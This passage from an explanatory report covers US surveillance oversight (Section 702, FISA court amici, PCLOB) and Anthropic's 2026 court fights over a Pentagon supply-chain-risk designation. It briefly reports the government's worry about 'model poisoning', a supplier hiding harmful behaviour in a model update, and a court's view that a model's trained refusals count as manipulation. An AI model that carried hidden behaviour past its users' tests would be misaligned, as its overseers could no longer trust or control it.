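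AT&T cooperated, and in January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought a class action on behalf of AT&T customers. The suit drew on documents from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who had seen a secure room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. In July a district judge, Vaughn Walker, refused to dismiss the case, and dozens of similar lawsuits against telephone companies joined it in his court.

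Congress ended these lawsuits in July 2008, in the same law that created Section 702. The law required a judge to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but did not decide whether the surveillance had been lawful. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

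Supporters of the immunity argued that companies had helped in good faith after a national emergency and would refuse next time without it. That's a fair point about the companies, which could not easily check the government's legal advice. But immunity also made them less likely to refuse an unlawful request, and it prevented lawsuits against the defendants about whom outsiders had the best evidence. Attorney General Bondi's letters to Apple and Google about TikTok had a similar purpose, but the 2008 protection came from Congress.

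### Why outsiders could not get a ruling

People who suspected that the government was collecting their messages could still sue the government, but two legal doctrines stopped almost all of them.

The first is standing, the rule that whoever sues must have suffered a concrete injury or be about to suffer one. Amnesty International and other groups challenged Section 702 on the day it became law. They worked with people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and said they were already paying for travel to avoid using the telephone. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. The majority held that the groups had to show that interception was "certainly impending", which they could not do because the government keeps its targets secret.

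The majority said Section 702 could still be challenged, because the government has to notify criminal defendants before it uses evidence from such surveillance against them. The government's lawyers had told the Court the same. But the Justice Department had not been notifying defendants when the evidence against them came indirectly from the surveillance, and it gave the first notice in October 2013, more than five years after the law took effect.

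The second doctrine is the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. If a case can't proceed fairly without the secret evidence, the court may dismiss it. The Supreme Court set out the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force plane crash wanted the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold the report without any judge reading it. When the families obtained it decades later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and, in their view, no military secrets.

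The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, ran into both doctrines when it sued the NSA in March 2015. It argued that it had so much traffic, spread so widely, that anyone monitoring the internet's main cables must be copying some of it. Both sides hired network experts to argue about whether such copying was technically unavoidable. In September 2021 an appeals court decided that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to continue, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. By then, no court had ruled on whether the collection was lawful.

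If an agency used an AI company's model to sort people's messages, those people would face the same difficulty as Amnesty, because they would need to know that the agency had their messages.

### Outside advocates and technical experts

In June 2015, Congress responded to the Snowden disclosures with the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records and gave the surveillance court a standing panel of outside advisers, called *amici curiae* (friends of the court). The court must appoint one when a case involves a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case. Before 2015, the court had rarely used amici and had no settled process for choosing them, according to EPIC's *Reforming 702*.

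EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists 12 people the court had designated by 2023 as eligible to advise it as amici curiae. Most were lawyers, but five were technical experts, including Robert T. Lee, a specialist in digital forensics, and Wayne Chung, the chief technology officer of a security company. The court's own *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* shows that one of the first lawyers designated was Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo in 2008.

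The court has appointed amici sparingly. Later in June 2015, Judge James Boasberg declined to appoint one even though he agreed that the case raised a novel question, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The surveillance had begun under an emergency procedure with a seven-day limit. The court made four appointments in 2015. In 2024, it and the court of review made seven in total. None of the five technical experts on the 2023 list was appointed in 2024.

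*Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a review of the first five years, called the record "mixed at best" and found several apparently novel cases in which the court had appointed no amicus. Because so little of the court's record is public, Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former judges of the court and three former government lawyers for the *Yale Law Journal*.

Amici may also have an effect when they don't appear. The government withdrew three FISA collection requests in 2017 rather than let an amicus review them, according to the emptywheel blog post *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018). If so, the prospect of an opponent stopped some doubtful surveillance, but it also meant that no judge ruled on the legal questions. The Administrative Office reported no such withdrawals for 2024.

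In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and required the court to appoint at least one amicus for every certification, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court must then normally rule within 60 days. It has since appointed amici for every Section 702 submission through the 2025 certifications, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. In the report's example of their influence, amici warned in 2025 that a new category of collection on drug trafficking would expose more information about Americans when the NSA helped to vet foreign travellers. The court addressed the point, and the government put further limits on sharing such information.

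The 2024 law also weakened the amici. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, objected that it restricted the issues they may address and favoured former government officials for the role. The limit on issues seems the more serious obstacle to catching technical errors, because the judges had not known to ask about either the 2009 or the 2011 problem.

Congress also allowed its party leaders and the senior members of four committees to attend the surveillance court's proceedings or send staff. PCLOB reports that the Justice Department's rules for these visits forbid observers to take notes, limit what they may discuss with colleagues and exclude them from some parts of the proceedings. In November 2025 the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee complained to the Attorney General about the restrictions.

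### Section 702 and its watchdog in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the surveillance court again objected to how agencies were using the technology. Analysts had used filters to pull Americans' messages out of intercepted data without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires for a search, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of surveillance. The government's own 180-day period for reviewing the ruling for release ended on 13 September. The ruling was still secret when Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November.

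The dispute is about whether filtering search results counts as a new search, which is similar to the 2009 question about the alert list. It also affects how reliable the official statistics are. PCLOB's staff reported that FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and that 98.5% of those made in the first months after the 2024 law complied with the rules. But *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy article in Homeland Security Newswire, points out that agencies can't count or audit searches they never logged. PCLOB's report does discuss an FBI filter that may have produced unlogged searches. The Justice Department's inspector general found no information affirmatively showing that FBI staff had used the filter to run such searches.

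Congress was meanwhile deciding whether to renew Section 702. It extended the law to 30 April (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026) and then for another 45 days. The House voted to renew it until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Talks on one more short extension broke down after Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official without demonstrated national security experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, *FISA*, 2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

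The surveillance law's lapse changed little at first, although an expiry date ought to be one of a legislature's strongest checks, since the legislature only has to do nothing for it to take effect. The law allows existing court approvals to run their full term, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Companies also keep their legal immunity for complying with existing orders, according to the Congressional Research Service. They still risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse, and the surveillance court has 30 days to resolve a challenge, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

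By late November Congress had not renewed the law. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Senator Mark Warner thought renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill, and the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

PCLOB could not give Congress a fully independent view. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. The only remaining member, Beth Williams, had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. Two of the fired members, Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued and won in May, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. The judge, Reggie Walton, had written the 2009 ruling on telephone records.

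An appeals court stayed Walton's decision on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel reasoned that the statute did not expressly limit the president's power to remove members, and that PCLOB only analyses and advises and doesn't decide cases. The two men replied that without them PCLOB lacked the quorum it needed to work, but the panel did not think this justified reinstating them.

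In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may remove the leaders of independent agencies, according to Votebeat's *Trump fires all Election Assistance Commission members, leaving agency unable to act* (2026). *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that Felten and LeBlanc's lawyer was still arguing in November that Congress had meant PCLOB to be independent. He may be right about what Congress meant, but after *Slaughter* that would probably not be enough.

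PCLOB's favourable April 2026 report on Section 702 therefore came from its staff and a single member. Wyden told people not to be fooled by it. A spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report is still useful because it is detailed and discloses some unflattering facts, but a president who can dismiss reviewers at will can also choose which ones remain.

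### Where other judges can get technical facts

Unlike judges on the surveillance court, most federal judges hear from both sides, and each side can hire experts to challenge the other's claims. A judge who still doesn't understand the technology can get help in several ways. The times below are rough because they depend heavily on the case.

| Source of help | Time it adds | Whom the judge relies on |
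|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Usually a day in court after a few weeks' preparation | The two sides and their experts |
| Court-appointed expert under Rule 706 of the evidence rules | Months, sometimes years | Someone the judge chooses and both sides may question |
| Special master, an outsider who handles part of a case | Months, plus time for objections | The master, though the judge reviews the findings |
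| *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* | Hours of reading | Scholars and judges who may have written it years earlier |
| Cleared counsel, lawyers allowed to see classified evidence | Weeks or months for a new clearance | The executive, which decides who gets clearance |

Tutorials are the quickest way for a court to learn about a technical subject. In 2018 Judge William Alsup ordered one on climate science in a lawsuit against oil companies and held it about three weeks later. But each side chooses what to teach, so a tutorial works best when the two sides disagree more about the law than about the technology.

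An expert appointed under Rule 706 is more independent. The judge can ask the parties for nominations or pick someone they did not suggest, and in most civil cases the parties share the cost. Judges seldom use the rule. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, only 20% of the district judges who responded had ever appointed such an expert. The process can also be slow. Four scientists whom a judge appointed in 1996 to study whether silicone breast implants caused disease did not report until late 1998. Finding someone who understands frontier AI models but has no ties to the companies or the government could itself take a while.

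Special masters can do more than advise, and parties may fight their appointment for that reason. In December 1997 a judge appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, as special master to examine whether Microsoft had violated an agreement with the Justice Department by tying its web browser to Windows. Microsoft objected, and an appeals court halted Lessig's work in February 1998. In June it ruled that the judge could not give him the central questions of the case to decide without the parties' consent.

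The *Reference Manual* takes up almost none of a judge's time, but it goes out of date. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the current, fourth edition at the end of 2025, 14 years after the third, with a new chapter on AI. The manual is also subject to political pressure. In February 2026, the Center removed the climate science chapter from its version after Republican state attorneys general complained that the chapter was biased.

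Several of these tools help little when a court reviews an agency's decision on the administrative record, because the court normally takes no new evidence. This is especially true of an appeals court that hears the challenge first, as the D.C. Circuit did when Anthropic and the government disputed how much control a supplier keeps over a model after delivery. Such a court can still ask for more briefs or send the matter back to the agency for a better explanation.

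Classified evidence is harder still. In criminal cases and in lawsuits by Guantánamo prisoners, lawyers with security clearances can see much of what the government shows the judge. In other civil cases, judges have rarely been able to force the government to share classified material with the other side's lawyers, and the executive can withdraw a lawyer's clearance. In 2025 Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at several law firms whose work or lawyers he objected to, though district judges struck down the orders against the four firms that sued. Federal judges need no clearance, so they can read the secret evidence without the other side's lawyers, but they then have only the government's description of the technology, as the surveillance court did in 2006 and 2008.

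## Anthropic's case in California

On 9 March 2026, Anthropic sued the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and several other agencies in the federal district court for northern California. Unlike the surveillance court, this court heard both sides in public, and the government had to give its reasons within eight days.

### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since November 2024. The usage policy for the military's version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

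Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the department did not object for more than a year. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, and the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

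The department reasonably did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out, and no commander would want to depend on calling one for an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company was not claiming a say in military decisions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

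Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though some would have up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed designations under two statutes. The California case concerned the designation under Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, while a lawsuit in the D.C. Circuit dealt with the other.

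### What Section 3252 allows

Congress passed this provision in the NDAA for 2011, after the Pentagon reported that globalisation of the technology industry had made it easier to slip malicious code into military systems. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, the Secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops, and limit what he discloses about the decision.

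The U.S. Code defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The department had never before applied the label to an American company.

A contractor facing an ordinary ban gets notice and a chance to contest it. Congress left those steps out of Section 3252, presumably because it had foreign spies and saboteurs in mind, and required the Secretary to do three other things before he excludes anyone:

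1. consult procurement officials or other relevant officials;
2. determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
3. notify the relevant congressional committees and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not do.

The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 does not authorise the Secretary to exclude a company from other agencies' contracts, or to forbid defence contractors from dealing with it in their unrelated business.

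### Seventeen days to an injunction

Anthropic asked for an emergency order when it filed. Lin chose the slightly slower preliminary injunction process so that both sides could submit evidence. The government handed over a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, with its reply on 17 March. Anthropic had never seen the memo. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

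Anthropic answered three days later with a sworn statement from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. He said that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the military's classified systems, and that the model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department tests before using. Michael had until the morning of 24 March to dispute this and did not. On 17 March he had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his new declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

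In the California case, an opponent who understood the technology dealt with a mistaken claim in a week, whereas the surveillance court had twice taken two years and eight months to learn that the government had misdescribed a system.

At the hearing that afternoon, the government's lawyer said he knew of no statute that let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic, and that this part of the post had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had written it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." According to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026), the government argued that the posts were doing no irreparable harm because they had no legal standing. But it refused to agree to an order against the ban on dealing with Anthropic, saying the department was still assessing the situation.

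Customers had already reacted to the posts. Three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed, and over 100 corporate customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Its finance chief estimated that the company could lose from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the government did not contest that the company would be unable to recover the losses from the government.

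Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that the government's lawyers also said the designation was a response to Anthropic's attempt to limit the military's use of Claude, not to its public opposition. Lin was not persuaded, and on 26 March she found that Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and the designation were all probably unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred 17 agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and the department from enforcing Hegseth's ban or the designation.

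In Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, a law firm that says Lin drew on its writing called her opinion "a sweeping, if not unexpected, rebuke". The firm is hardly neutral, but its lack of surprise makes sense given how much the government had conceded.

### The final ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the rest of the case by summary judgment, which allows a judge to rule without a trial when the two sides do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters. By then the government had certified its administrative record, which she called "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael's four pages were still the entire rationale, and he had written them after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The only supporting document from before the announcements was a contractor's background report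 of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the risks he described.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its public statements, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. Michael's memo made the motive easy to show, because it listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

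The government argued that a position in a contract negotiation is not protected speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even if a contract is also at stake. The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating if its real objection had been to the company's statements. Lin thought the record showed instead that officials wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal.

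She found it harder to answer the argument that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. This is plausible on its face, since Anthropic refused and criticised the department at almost the same time, making it hard to tell which provoked Hegseth. But the restrictions had been in place throughout the department's use of Claude, and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.

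The government had also changed its explanation. In March its lawyers told Lin that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had agreed to the terms. By the summer they said the department feared secret changes to the model, whatever rights the department had under the contract. Lin took this as a concession that agreeing would not have saved Anthropic. The lawyers may not have meant to concede that much, but the two positions are hard to reconcile.

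Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the bans went well beyond a customer's decision to stop buying, and that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

Lin ruled that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work. The government said the company could ask for reconsideration afterwards, or sue. Lin replied that only real urgency justifies acting first, and the department had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required advance notice for Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

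The designation also failed under Section 3252. Lin read the statute's definition of supply chain risk as covering covert acts such as hidden code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government argued that predicting such risks is the department's special expertise, so she should give it the most deference. She accepted that she owed the department deference but found that it had given no reason to expect sabotage. She wrote that if distrust of a stubborn supplier were enough for a designation, the limits Congress had set would mean nothing.

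The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees included any discussion of alternatives. Michael had written the risk assessment in place of the intelligence under secretary while still negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because Congress had required these steps in place of the usual hearing.

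Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext because she could not reconcile a genuine fear of sabotage with the government's other actions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and according to news reports the NSA and NASA began using it. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

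The inference from Mythos and the Defense Production Act seems weaker than the one from the email, because a department can badly need a product and still distrust its maker, and depending on an unwilling supplier is itself a risk. But the government did not give this explanation. Mythos appeared only five weeks after the designation, so rapid AI progress helped Anthropic in this case by giving officials a new reason to work with it while their lawyers were calling it untrustworthy.

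The government won on one point. Citing the steel seizure case, Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump lacked the power. The ban still failed because it was retaliatory and came without notice. Whether a president could order a similar ban for a lawful reason is still undecided.

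### How much the judge had to understand about AI

For most of this, Lin needed to read dates, letters and a statutory definition. She also used Ramasamy's technical evidence, but wrote that she did not need it to conclude that the designation violated the statute. The evidence mattered more to the due process claim, because it showed that the department's main fear rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have cleared up if asked.

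By the summer the government was relying on the danger of "model poisoning", in which a supplier hides harmful behaviour in a new version of a model. It is not obvious whether testing would reveal behaviour that a skilled developer had hidden. Lin did not have to decide that question, because the department offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI model.

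If the department had submitted a serious expert study of the limits of testing, the judge would have faced a real technical dispute. She would have had to rely on two interested parties to explain it, with a strong reason to defer to one of them. The case is therefore little evidence of how well a judge would handle such a dispute.

Access to documents made a much bigger difference. Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only by suing, and Michael's memo gave Lin direct evidence of motive. Section 3252 would have allowed the department to limit disclosure in some circumstances, but the department filed the whole administrative record publicly. More careful officials who wanted to punish a company would have posted nothing, spent some weeks on the paperwork and left the press out of the memo. They might not have needed a designation at all, and outsiders might never have been able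 to prove what they were doing. Lin noted that the department could enforce Hegseth's ban "by quietly declining" to give new contracts to companies that dealt with Anthropic.

### What stayed in force

The days below count from the announcements of 27 February.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | In force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth post their directives | Both bans |
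| 3 March | 4 | Hegseth signs the designations | Both bans and both designations |
| 26 March | 27 | Lin grants the injunction but suspends it for seven days | Both bans and both designations |
| 2 April | 34 | The suspension ends and the government appeals | The designation under the other statute |
| 27 August | 181 | Lin issues her final ruling | The designation under the other statute |

Lin's first ruling took five days longer than the first ruling against the steel seizure. But it gave the winner relief sooner, because no higher court put it on hold. Lin had suspended it for a week so the government could seek an emergency stay, but the government never did. On 22 April the government moved to pause its appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, and Anthropic agreed.

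Most of the case's practical effect came from the early injunction. On 5 March the department had told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The final ruling came five days before that deadline. Without the injunction, Anthropic would have won its case just as the removal was due to finish.

The government may have let the injunction stand because it restricted the department so little. Lin wrote in the order that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch suppliers, as long as it followed ordinary procurement law and the constitution. She repeated in August that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, which both sides had agreed on from the start. She also declined to say who was right about autonomous weapons and surveillance, which she considered a public policy question and not one for her court. Her rulings therefore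 left in place Hegseth's instruction that every AI contract must allow any lawful use, so a company can still lose the military's business for wanting the same two exceptions.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and before the injunction one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. After the August ruling, MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon was going ahead with its transition away from Anthropic. It is unclear how much of the military's work had moved by then. The government argued during the summer that Anthropic had suffered little harm, partly because the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

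In August Lin ruled that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction and that the designation should be set aside. She left the terms to a separate order. The government wanted her to send the designation back to the department for correction and leave it in force meanwhile, but she refused because the errors went beyond procedure. She also refused to delay the permanent injunction by a week, since the government had complied with the earlier one for more than five months without identifying any harm. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

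On 3 September, a week after the ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* presented this as contradicting the judge, which it did if he meant the designation under Section 3252. He more likely meant the other designation, which Lin's ruling did not cover and the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend. He had made that argument explicitly in March, hours after the injunction, when he also complained of "dozens of factual errors" in Lin's opinion, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In the words the Examiner quoted, he did not say which designation he meant, and a contractor who read them could easily have concluded that the ruling had changed nothing.

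## Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit

The designation that survived Judge Lin's ruling was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Hegseth had signed it and the one she set aside on 3 March 2026. Both followed from Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The two courts had reached opposite results about the same events within a month, and their disagreement had little to do with how Claude works.

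### A wider statute and a direct route to an appeals court

The relevant part of FASCSA, Section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier from the agency's information technology contracts and their subcontracts. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), FASCSA covers the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a product's design, operation or maintenance, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Section 3252, the statute in the California case, covers only what "an adversary" might do.

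FASCSA also gives suppliers a right to advance notice, which Section 3252 does not. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* and the court's opinion describe the usual steps:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action because they see a significant supply chain risk.
2. The agency notifies the supplier and lets it respond.
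3. The agency head determines in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

An agency head can postpone the notice after finding that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth made that finding on 3 March, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, although the department then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

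A supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit to review its exclusion, and no other court may do so. No trial judge hears witnesses or settles disputed facts first. In Anthropic's case, the appeals judges worked from written briefs and a 422-page appendix in four volumes, and gave each side 15 minutes for oral argument, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

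Skipping the trial court didn't save Anthropic time. It filed both cases on 9 March, and Lin issued her final ruling after 171 days and the D.C. Circuit after 200. Some of the delay probably arose because the department acted first and heard Anthropic afterwards. Anthropic had the department's decision on its request for reconsideration by 4 June, two weeks after oral argument. The court then joined a second petition to the first and took three more briefs, the last on 3 August.

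### No relief in April

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, 13 days after Lin granted her injunction.

The judges did not consider who was likely to win. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, they accepted that Anthropic faced some irreparable harm, since the government could not be made to pay damages later. But they described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during "an active military conflict". They did agree to speed up the case. The docket records no dissent, even from Henderson, who sided with Anthropic in September.

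A stay would not have forced the department to use Claude, because the department could have stopped buying it under ordinary procurement law. It would mainly have let contractors keep using Claude in their work for the department. Still, the judges had only four weeks' worth of filings, and a mistake about a weapons system in wartime could have led to deaths. Their caution is understandable, but it left the designation in force for the whole case.

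### Whether training counts as manipulation

Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" referred to hostile acts, because the phrase ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, disagreed. He thought a supplier manipulates a product by arranging, operating or controlling it, whatever the supplier's motive. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes him as saying the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

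Under that definition, Anthropic had little chance of winning on the statute. It trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, training shapes the model's design, and a refusal denies the user a function. Katsas therefore called manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also said he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He saw no conflict with Lin's ruling because hers concerned a statute about adversaries.

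The wording supports Katsas. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the earlier statute had "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one item in the list. But his reading could cover every software company, because they all arrange and control their own products. The second half of the definition might have narrowed it, but that half ends with the catch-all "otherwise manipulate". The main remaining limit is that the agency head must find an exclusion necessary, and courts are reluctant to question such findings.

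Henderson would have ruled that FASCSA did not authorise the designation. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

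She had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the argument on 19 May, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. But Henderson does not consistently oppose Hegseth. Earlier that month, she had been the only judge on another panel who was receptive to the government's arguments for his disciplinary action against Senator Mark Kelly.

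Some readings fall in between. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that FASCSA might cover a supplier whose recklessness made sabotage possible, but that Hegseth had not alleged this. A court could also limit "manipulate" to changes the buyer doesn't know about. The law would then cover a well-meaning supplier that hid a restriction, but not one that wrote it into the contract.

### How much evidence the department needed

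The majority then asked whether the department's view of the risk was reasonable, an easier test to pass than whether it was correct. Courts review most agency decisions roughly this way, and they give the executive even more room when it predicts threats to national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Supreme Court said that such predictions belong to officials with the necessary expertise and that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess them. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports that the government's lawyers argued deference is "at its apex" in this area.

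Katsas found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic admitted that it encoded restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

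This deference applied to the facts and predictions. Katsas interpreted FASCSA by what he considered its plain words, because *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves. On a rehearing, judges who read "manipulate" more narrowly could therefore rule for Anthropic without questioning the department's military judgment.

According to Mondaq, both courts had essentially the same record, yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had called it "slim". The courts differed largely because they applied different statutes. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage and found none. Katsas needed evidence that Claude might refuse a task, which Anthropic had supplied by describing its training methods.

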